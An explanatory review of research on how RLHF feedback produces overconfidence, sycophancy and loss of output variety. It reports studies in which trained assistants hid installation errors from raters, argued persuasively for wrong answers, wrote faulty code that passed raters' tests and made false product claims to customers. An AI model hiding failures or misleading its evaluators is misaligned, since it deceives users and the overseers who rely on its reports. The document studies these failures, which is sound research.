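"Taming Overconfidence in LLMs: Reward Calibration in RLHF" tested reward models on RewardBench, a test set that pairs a better and a worse answer to each prompt. The paper added an instruction to state confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, then attached random scores to the existing answers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. The scores therefore carried no information about quality. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the confident copy.

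The reward models preferred high confidence on both better and worse answers. That preference is defensible for the better answers, since someone who is right should sound sure, but a flawless rater would usually prefer low confidence on the worse ones. When Leng and colleagues attached a low confidence score to the better answer and a high one to the worse answer, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without any scores.

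Although this bias counts as flawed feedback, an audit of the raters' choices could easily miss it. According to Leng and colleagues, preference datasets generally contain neither requests for a confidence score nor answers that give one. The reward model must therefore have extended a pattern it learned from other text, perhaps that assured language accompanies good answers.

Leng and colleagues tried two fixes. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model and needs no new labels. They made four versions of each pair by adding high and low confidence scores to both answers, then trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on the chosen answer and low confidence on the rejected one.

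The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses it. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining answer, and compares the result with a running average of recent scores. The adjusted reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, r̄ is the running average, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A stated confidence of 90% adds 0.8 to the reward if the answer scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below.

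Both repairs were tested on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, using six sets of questions. Ordinary PPO generally improved accuracy but left stated confidence less well calibrated than after supervised fine-tuning. Both repairs lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) relative to ordinary PPO and kept accuracy similar or better. On grade-school math problems, for example, PPO-M lowered Llama3-8B's ECE by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

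Leng and colleagues also tested the reward's effect on training by using prompts that asked for confidence but scoring the responses with the original reward model. The resulting models were less well calibrated than those trained with the corrected reward, so exposure to the new prompts can't explain the whole improvement. With the same training algorithm, correcting what the reward favored improved calibration.

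Neither method guarantees calibration, though. PPO-C's adjustment is linear in stated confidence, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. The model's expected reward is highest if it states 100% confidence when its answer is likely to score above average and 0% when its answer is likely to score below. Both methods also assume that answers the reward model scores higher are more likely to be correct.

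### Raters and hedging

Most people never ask an assistant for a confidence score and instead judge its confidence from phrases such as "I think" or "I'm certain", or from the absence of such phrases. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed people the openings of answers to hard questions about capital cities. When the answer began with a hedge, participants chose to look it up about 90% of the time. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when it began with a confident phrase, and about as often when it began with a plain statement such as "The answer is". A model that stops hedging therefore sounds sure even if it doesn't use confident phrases.

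Zhou and colleagues then examined an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project and four datasets used to train it. They found that raters were biased against uncertainty rather than in favor of emphatic certainty. Hedges were more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones (5.02% against 4.47%), and in direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), although the researchers had expected raters to favor them.

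The reward model showed this preference much more strongly. On questions about capitals, it gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged openings means raters should choose the plain version more than 99% of the time. Raters' actual preference was much weaker. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the test used isolated phrases and the training data contained longer texts that differed in many ways. Still, a mild preference among raters can become a large difference in reward on a particular kind of prompt.

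Raters may also have had good reasons to reject hedged answers. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their certainty, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and confident ones 53%. A rater who always chose the correct answer would therefore often reject the hedged one. Zhou and colleagues did not match the texts in the preference datasets on correctness, so their counts can't separate dislike of hedging from dislike of mistakes.

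The behavior of trained models is consistent with a learned bias toward confident language. In the GPT-3 family, the pretrained and supervised fine-tuned models hedged more often than they used confident phrases, and the RLHF model did the reverse. Llama 2 changed in the same direction between its pretrained and chat versions, but the chat version had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

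These findings address only one part of the calibration artifact, overconfident wording, which feedback plausibly explains. The audits did not examine the probabilities that models assign to their answers, so they do not undermine the argument that maximizing a correctness reward distorts those probabilities.

### How much raters favor agreement

Sharma and colleagues studied 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the better of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these comparisons. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same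 data, so the features captured much of what could be predicted about the choices.

Other features being equal, raters preferred answers that matched the user's views. Such agreement was consistently among the best predictors of their choices, though not always the best. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Raters also favored truthful answers, a preference that conflicts with favoring agreement when the user is wrong.

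Even a small preference can matter after optimization, as the earlier worked example showed. But the regression doesn't establish that agreeing responses to real prompts earn higher rewards, because it estimates the effect of agreement after accounting for truthfulness and everything else that changes with agreement.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, asked whether raters reward agreement when the user is wrong or mostly when the user is right, which the regression had left open. They used a language model to classify the user's claim, for example as valid, contested or invalid, and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model matched the majority of three human labelers 92% of the time on a set of 299 test answers.

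They applied it to HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people comparing models on an open website, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries. The figures below give the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
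|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The most common result in every dataset was a tie, and raters often preferred agreement where it was appropriate. This is evidence against the idea that raters simply like flattery. In the last row, where users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, people on Chatbot Arena strongly favored validation, while annotators for Community Alignment slightly favored pushback. The datasets differ in their users, prompts and instructions, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the difference.

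Rewarding agreement might cause problems even when the agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a dataset with many valid claims can learn to associate agreeing with reward.

### When sycophantic answers beat correct ones

Averages over ordinary conversations include few hard cases, so Sharma and colleagues built a set of 266 common misconceptions. About half came from the podcast *Maintenance Phase*, which covers health fads, and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular errors. GPT-4 helped generate the rest. They then compared a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception with two kinds of correction.

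Claude 2's reward model preferred the sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison was uneven, because the correction told the user that the claim was wrong without explaining why, while the sycophantic answer was the one that another Anthropic reward model had scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. When the correction included an explanation, Claude 2's reward model usually preferred the correction. But on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the reward model still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

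Crowdworkers showed a similar pattern. The five people who judged each pair, without internet access, tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. None of them was the user who held the misconception, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement, and their errors look more like a failure to tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth.

Sharma and colleagues also ran something close to the flawless-feedback test. They told a model to answer sycophantically, generated 4,096 answers for each misconception, and selected the best one using different reward models. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers selected with Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those selected by an oracle that always chose a truthful answer if the model had written one. The candidates and the method of selection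 were the same, so the difference came from the feedback.

This is strong evidence that better feedback would reduce sycophancy under best-of-N selection, but the setting was artificial. The model was deliberately sycophantic, and even selecting with Claude 2's reward model made its responses more truthful than they were without selection.

### Raters' passing states

All these audits treat a rater's preferences as stable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose checking whether preferences shift with the rater's state during the work. A rater who has spent hours reading distressing material might begin to favor warmer or more soothing answers.

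A rater state shift is a sustained change in the rater's condition, such as attention or mood, brought on by the work or by outside pressures. It becomes a rater state confound when a recorded choice reflects that condition instead of a stable judgment of the answers. If raters who work under the same conditions shift in the same direction, the result is correlated rater state bias.

Random variation in raters' moods tends to average out over many labels, but a mood shift that raters share biases the result. Suppose rested raters choose a soothing answer over an equally good neutral one 50% of the time, strained raters choose it 70% of the time, and strained raters supply 30% of the labels. The soothing answer then wins 56% of comparisons, and more labels collected under the same conditions would only measure that 56% more precisely. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often,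 the optimal model at β = 0.1 gives the soothing one 92% of the time. Checking agreement between raters might miss the problem, because they may all have shifted together.

The proposal is so far a hypothesis with a plan for a pilot study. Most public evidence of strain among annotation workers concerns content moderation and safety labeling, not the ranking of answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain could carry over to ranking when the same people do both jobs. They would look for traces in public models by measuring how early and how strongly an answer validates the user's feelings, and how much validation comes before any redirection. Such a pattern could have many other causes, and they do not claim to infer any model's training history from it. A more direct test would link raters' choices to their workload, breaks and earlier tasks, which public datasets rarely include.

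### From biased feedback to a trained model's behavior

Both the feedback and the objective may therefore contribute to mode collapse and overconfidence, and their effects can combine. Suppose the reference model tells two stories 60% and 40% of the time, the more common one is better by 0.05, and β is 0.1. With unbiased raters, the optimal model tells the common story 71% of the time. If raters also have a typicality weight α of 0.1, this rises to 79%. If the stories were equally good but the raters kept that bias, it would be 69%. Correcting the feedback would thus remove only some of the narrowing.

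An audit can't provide these numbers for a real model. Even if the data contains a bias, the model may not have learned it, because the reward model may pick up a different pattern that predicts the same choices. The reward model may also learn something that an audit of the labels would miss, as it apparently did with confidence scores. The size of the effect also depends on the reference model, the training prompts and the strength of optimization, none of which appears in a table of raters' choices.

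Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a separate experiment with an AI judge to test whether a bias in feedback affects a model's behavior. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favor sycophancy. For each value, a language model wrote one set of grading instructions that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. The instructions emphasizing social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B on the judge's scores, using the same algorithm and prompts throughout.

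After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points after 10 steps. It was in the same direction for all 20 values, but the direction varied when the team chose values at random. The experiment shows that biased grading can make a model more sycophantic, and that the effect grows with training. It doesn't measure how much of any deployed model's sycophancy came from its raters, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no models on the human comparisons they audited. Measuring the effect of those comparisons would require retraining on corrected preference pairs while keeping the objective fixed.

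## Whether better raters would be enough

Even if flawed feedback causes sycophancy, better hiring or training of raters would address only some of the reasons they can approve of a sycophantic answer.

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will cure their flu, and the assistant agrees. The claim is false because flu is caused by a virus. One rater might approve the answer because they are tired and skimming. Another might notice the mistake but still prefer the friendly answer to a correction that sounds preachy. A third might not know whether the claim is true and have no way to look it up.

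Skimming is the easiest of these problems to fix, with better pay, clearer instructions or shorter shifts. It is also the least likely to cause sycophancy by itself. Suppose careful raters prefer the correction in 80% of comparisons, and a quarter of all ratings are random clicks. The correction still wins 72.5% of the time, so it still gets the higher reward, but by a smaller margin. Carelessness creates a bias toward agreement only if careless raters tend to favor agreement, perhaps because a pleasant answer is easier to accept at a glance. But careful raters can still prefer agreement, and even a fair-minded expert can reward a falsehood when information is missing.

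### How much people like agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that people like agreement. The researchers first compared 11 language models with human advisers, and the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The community had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Given statements about harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto unapproved work, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

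Cheng and colleagues tested how people respond to such answers in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being at fault in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o. Participants rated the quality of affirming replies about 9 to 15% higher. In the live chats, they also trusted the affirming model more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Chatting with the affirming model also left them more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

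The live experiment had no neutral condition. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The critical version therefore condemned people whose conduct may have been fine, so some of their displeasure may have been fair. The imagined disputes don't have this problem, because the critical reply matched the community's verdict. Participants still preferred the affirming reply there. Rewriting the replies in a warmer or more machine-like style made little difference to the ratings, so a friendly tone alone doesn't explain the preference.

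Participants often described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest. Many apparently took its agreement for good advice, so they weren't choosing pleasantness over truth. Telling such raters to value honesty might change little, since they think they already do.

People still tend to prefer a sycophantic assistant when a neutral one is available. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people chatted briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Asking raters which answer is more useful,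 instead of which assistant they prefer, might therefore reduce the bias. It probably wouldn't eliminate it, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also rated affirming answers higher in quality.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that people dislike pushback more than they enjoy extra flattery. The study compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be very sycophantic, and a default without such instructions. When a simulated user kept disputing the model's answers, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the very sycophantic version 9%. But when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four, they gave the accuracy-first version an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the very sycophantic one,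 and were less satisfied with it. Neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the default.

A reward model trained on these ratings would penalize disagreement but give little extra reward for more sycophancy than the model already showed. But Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from agreement, so the accuracy-first version may have been rated lower because of how it disagreed. If so, training a model to correct people more gracefully could narrow the gap.

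None of these studies trained a model on its participants' ratings. Most participants were also judging how an assistant had treated them, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest in that situation. Independent raters may like agreement less, and Sharma and colleagues found only a modest preference for it when they audited crowdworkers' choices.

### How a careful rater can reward a hidden failure

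*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an attempt to train a robot hand to grasp an object using people's judgments of flat images. The hand instead learned to move into the viewers' line of sight to the object, because they couldn't distinguish this from reaching for it on a screen. The viewers were misled because they had no view from the side, not because they were careless or biased.

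Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF does in such cases. Their rater sees an observation o, forms a belief about what might have happened, and values the observation at the average over those possibilities:

$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Here s is a possible course of events, G(s) is its true value to the rater, and B(s | o) is the probability the rater assigns to s after seeing o. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns G_obs instead of G, then trains the model to maximize G_obs. DPO has the same problem.

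One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the rater reads. Suppose an installation works half the time and is worth 6 when it does. A failure is worth −2 if the error is visible and −3 if it is hidden, because the user then doesn't know that anything needs fixing. The assistant can also skip the installation, which is worth 0.

A blank log can mean either that the assistant skipped the installation or that it hid a failure. Suppose the rater has good reason to think that one blank log in five hides a failure, because that was the rate before training. The rater then values a blank log at 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.6, which is better than a visible error at −2. The assistant's three options compare as follows:

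| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

Training therefore favors hiding errors, although showing them is better for the user. The rater's judgments were all reasonable for the model that produced the examples, but they go out of date as training changes the model, because eventually a log is blank only when the model has hidden a failure.

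Raters who learned this could remove the incentive. In this example, hiding errors no longer increases the assistant's reward once raters believe that more than two-thirds of blank logs hide a failure. But suspicion can also teach the assistant to show too much. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant turns on a long, detailed log that the user would rather not see. If the rater assumes that silence means skipped work, the assistant learns to produce the long log every time.

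Lang and colleagues describe two behaviors. In deceptive inflation, the model looks better by making the rater overestimate it more. In overjustification, the model makes the rater underestimate it less but does worse by the rater's own values. They prove that if a worse model scores higher under RLHF than the truly best one, the worse model must show at least one of these behaviors, assuming that the same events always look the same to the rater.

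In three of four small simulated cases, correcting for what the rater couldn't see led to the best behavior where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, no number of comparisons could reveal how much the rater minds the assistant suppressing errors, because a successful installation produces the same log with or without the suppression. The method also requires knowing what raters believe when they see each log, which would be hard to establish outside a simulation.

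A rater who can't look up a fact is in much the same position. If the assistant confidently agrees that antibiotics cure flu, the rater sees the answer but not the failed treatment. The resulting sycophancy still counts as caused by feedback under the flawless-feedback test, since a rater who saw everything would prefer an answer that corrected the user. But the cause is missing information rather than a bad habit, so telling the rater to be more careful wouldn't help.

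### The argument that approval is the wrong target

Some critics of RLHF would say that this problem would remain with any group of raters. The reward records whether raters approve of an answer, not whether it is beneficial, and every rater sometimes approves of bad answers. Training searches for whatever wins approval, deserved or not, and agreeing with people is a well-known way to win it. On this view, sycophancy is part of what developers asked for when they made approval the target, and replacing the raters only changes which kinds of flattery work.

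Better judges might not be enough, because a model can offset the improvement by trying more answers. Suppose 5% of the false answers a model could write would fool a judge and outscore every truthful answer. If the model tries 64 false answers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. With a judge who is fooled by only 1% of false answers, the chance falls to 47%, but it returns to 96% if the model tries five times as many false answers (320).

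The calculation assumes that some false answers can be rated above the best truthful ones. If a judge reliably knows the subject, there may be no such answers for more search to find. The developer also decides how hard to search, so better judges combined with moderate optimization may be good enough in practice.

A larger gap in the argument is that it predicts a model will learn to please its *judge*, while sycophancy means agreeing with its *user*. The two coincide when users rate their own conversations, or when the judge shares the user's belief or enjoys seeing the user affirmed. An independent judge who thinks the user is wrong creates an incentive for the model to correct them. One of the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited slightly favored pushback against invalid moral claims. Rewarding approval will tend to produce answers that look good to the judge, but whether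 those answers are sycophantic depends on the judge.

### Trained and independent raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested raters who were independent, trained and paid for accuracy. The researchers hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages. After a training phase, they dropped raters who were too inaccurate, especially those who blindly agreed with the model, leaving 35. Each rater had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

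The raters judged answers from a 7-billion-parameter model before and after RLHF. RLHF with a reward model built for this task raised their approval of the answers by 6 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. On questions that both versions got wrong, the share of answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, that share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model had become better at inventing or selecting evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

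In a second task, students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after the model went through RLHF. The training reward imitated raters' usual practice of trying a few simple tests, and the model learned to write wrong programs that passed them.

These experiments support the argument from approval, since screening and paying raters didn't stop the model from getting better at fooling them. But the model had no user's opinion to agree with, so the result is persuasive error, not sycophancy. Independent raters might reduce sycophancy and still leave a model that is good at defending its mistakes. The raters also had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and the experiment doesn't show how well the trained model would have fooled people with much more time.

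But giving raters more time doesn't always solve the problem. *Open Problems* cites an earlier study in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries even with no time limit.

### AI judges and written principles

Developers can also have a language model compare the answers using written principles. An AI judge doesn't get tired, and developers can explicitly instruct it to treat agreeing with a false claim as a fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with opposite sets of grading instructions showed that such principles can make a difference.

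But the judge is also a trained model and may have the same bias. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, gave 11 models pairs of posts describing the same dispute from opposite sides. On average, the models told both parties they weren't in the wrong in 48% of pairs. The models were answering users in this test, and might be more impartial when comparing other models' answers.

This method also suggests a way to check a judge without deciding which party was right. If the judge rewards siding with the user whichever party the user is, it is rewarding sycophancy.

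An AI judge can lack the same information as a person. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B to play both the customer and the judge for a shopping assistant. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customer couldn't. When the judge compared conversations before finding out whether the purchase had met the customer's needs, training taught the assistant to make false claims about the products. In one example, it told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two models had this resolution, when neither did. Using an AI judge instead of a human one didn't prevent this, because the AI also had to rely on what the assistant said.

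### Feedback after the consequences

Liang and colleagues' solution is to delay the judgment. After the simulated customer makes a decision, another step simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K. The judge compares the conversations only after this step. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said about the product, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

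They then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people, one trained with immediate feedback and one with delayed feedback:

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

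Right after the chat, people were about equally happy with both assistants, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

This is strong evidence that delayed feedback reduces misleading sales talk, but the evidence that it reduces sycophancy is much weaker. On a separate benchmark, the sycophancy score was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training with immediate feedback, and 0.667 after training with delayed feedback. The difference is small, but the training covered only shopping, so delayed feedback on conversations in which users state false beliefs could have a larger effect.

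Delaying feedback will also work better for some kinds of advice than for others. A buyer soon finds out whether a television is 8K. Someone whose assistant told them not to apologize to a friend may never learn what an apology would have achieved, and may still be grateful for the advice a year later.

### Rewards that check the truth

The most direct reply to the argument from approval is to stop rewarding approval. In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues instead rewarded their models for choosing the right answer about the passage or writing a program that passed every test. Accuracy improved, and raters' tendency to accept wrong answers rose much less than under the original rewards. On the programming task, the raters also became better calibrated.

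This is close to the flawless-feedback test, and it indicates that the earlier damage came mostly from what the reward favored. But the reward was still flawed on the reading task, where it depended only on the final choice, so the explanations weren't very convincing and often left raters unsure.

Checking replies for truth can work for claims about medicine or history if the developer has reliable answers. But *ELEPHANT* points out that much of what people ask assistants has no reference answer, including whether they treated a friend fairly. The disputes in which participants preferred affirming replies had no reference answer either.

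### Tractable and fundamental problems

*Open Problems* offers another way to judge how far better raters could go, since it separates problems that are tractable within RLHF from fundamental ones. An appendix gives the reason for each label:

| Problem | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mode collapse | Tractable | Other kinds of reinforcement learning can aim for a spread of answers |
| Raters with harmful biases | Tractable | Developers can select and train raters better |
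| Careless mistakes | Tractable | Better conditions and quality checks can reduce them |
| Raters who see only part of what happened | Tractable | Developers can show raters everything the model saw |
| Tasks too hard for people to judge | Fundamental | Human ability is limited |
| Raters whom a model can mislead | Fundamental | People stay fallible, especially when training pushes against their judgment |

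The survey discusses GPT-4's loss of calibration under mode collapse, so it implicitly treats that loss as tractable too. The two side effects with the strongest case for being caused by the training objective are therefore both classed as tractable. Sycophancy appears both among the tractable problems and among the rest.

The survey seems optimistic in calling it a tractable problem that raters see only part of what happened. A rater can easily read a ten-line log, but nobody will read all of a log with several thousand lines. The survey acknowledges that presenting the information clearly may be difficult. At some point, the task becomes too hard for people to judge, which the survey calls a fundamental problem.

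### Whether approval as the target is a third cause

Side effects caused by rewarding approval count as feedback-caused under the flawless-feedback test, because the gap between approval and truth is a flaw in the feedback even if no available rater could close it. One could instead treat them as a third category, alongside objective-caused and feedback-caused effects.

The argument from approval is still useful because it leads to a different prediction about whether better raters can remove sycophancy. If sycophancy comes from raters' correctable habits, better raters should reduce it, and it should stay low as optimization gets stronger. If it comes from limits that any judge has, better raters should reduce it at first, but it should return with stronger optimization or a more capable model, mainly on claims the judges can't check and in forms they haven't learned to recognize. It shouldn't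 return where the reward is based on a direct check of the truth.

Some evidence supports the second pattern. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, both crowdworkers and a reward model were least reliable on the misconceptions that were hardest to recognize. But those tests didn't compare weak optimization with strong. A more direct experiment would train several models against the same improved raters, each with a smaller β than the last, and measure false agreement separately on claims the raters could and couldn't check.

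## Experiments that change the training data

The most direct way to test whether flawed feedback causes a side effect is to keep the training method fixed, change the data and measure the result. Researchers have done this for sycophancy. Reversing which of two answers a model learns to prefer can determine whether it often gives in to users or almost never does. For loss of variety, the best evidence comes from comparing models that went through similar training on different data. These models lost much of their variety before any reward training began.

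### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through three lines of training that start from the same pretrained base model. The Think line trains the model to reason step by step before answering. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples, all written by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line trains the model to answer directly, and its examples came from a wider range of sources, including several generations of GPT models. Both lines then went through DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero line skips supervised fine-tuning and DPO and applies RLVR directly to the base model.

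Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, removed any written reasoning, and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
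| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for the Think line's entire net loss, even though it has no reward to maximize. If two similar teachers wrote all the examples, a model that copies them perfectly will still have a narrow range of outputs.

The Instruct figures obscure a rise in variety during supervised fine-tuning. That stage started from the Think model, which had already fallen to 38% of the base model's variety, and the broader examples raised it to 62%. DPO then removed more than a third of the remaining variety.

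These results make reward maximization a poor explanation for most of the Think line's loss of variety, though they don't refute the theory that it leads to a narrow optimum. Reward maximization may explain more of the Instruct line's loss, since DPO and RLVR together cut the remaining variety by 45%. Reward training may also have contributed indirectly to the Think line's loss, because DeepSeek-R1 had gone through reinforcement learning. That training may have narrowed its answers, which the Think model would then have copied.

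The RL-Zero training had no KL penalty, but the reward didn't change the models very much, so the result is only limited evidence that maximizing reward preserves variety. On grade-school math problems, these models got 50 to 61% right on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Their stories were as varied as the base model's and no better, winning about half of the comparisons against it. In the Instruct line, RLVR reduced variety on the same math problems by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's variety.

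Some of the lost variety was variety in wrong answers, which is worth losing. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement using only correct answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a narrowing of the correct answers. On math, 57 to 64% remained, and on two programming tests, 38% and less than 10% remained. This check isn't possible for stories, which have no correct answers. Both supervised lines lost 63% of their variety on stories, although a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

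The two supervised lines lost variety in different ways but ended with nearly the same amount. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when variety disappears and how suddenly, but not how much remains, and that preserving more probably requires a different objective. The evidence that the data don't affect how much remains is thin, though. The Instruct line builds on the Think line's first stage, and both drew their DPO prompts from the same pool, so they may have ended up alike because of the data they share.

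The data was not assigned at random, and the model lines differ in prompts, answer format and training history as well as in number of teachers. Karouzos and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that the Think models' answers vary less because the models reason first. Making them answer without reasoning lowered accuracy but restored almost no variety. Other changes at answer time may restore more, as verbalized sampling did with other models. A proper test of the number of teachers would fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one with answers from two teachers and the other with answers from ten, and then put both through identical DPO.

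### Examples in which the user's opinion carries no information

Experiments that change the training data to study sycophancy go back at least to *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023). They studied Google's PaLM models and Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version, and found that instruction tuning alone increased sycophancy. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM repeated users' opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy 26% more often than its base model. Flan-PaLM models also tended to agree that 1 + 1 = 956446 if the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who believed it. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest model rejected such sums nearly every time.

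As a remedy, Wei and colleagues added training examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to the right answer. They turned labeled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, for instance that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. An invented user agreed or disagreed with each claim, and the correct answer depended only on whether the claim was true. They also dropped every claim that the model got wrong when the prompt mentioned no user. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, it can't learn from it that truth matters more than the user's opinion, and it may learn to guess. Without this filter, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically.

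After 1,000 steps of training, the models matched users' opinions 4.7 to 10% less often. All but the smallest model also rejected the false sums almost every time, whatever the user believed. The smallest began agreeing with all the false sums, perhaps because it had only been guessing which claims were true.

The experiment left out users who were right about a sum, so it can't fully rule out that the models had learned to disagree more. The repair also doesn't point to preference data as the cause, because Flan-PaLM's instruction tuning was supervised.

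*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a later method that takes the target answers from the model itself. Researchers record the model's answer to a plain question, then train it to give the same answer when the user favors a wrong option. Target answers from an older model could pass on that model's weaknesses.

### Retraining reward models on altered answers

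In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that reward models may overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. Three people judged each pair of answers, with 100 pairs per feature. On average, four open reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs.

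To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the reward models' training data in which neither answer had the feature. They exaggerated the feature in the rejected answer and trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer, which they left unchanged. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

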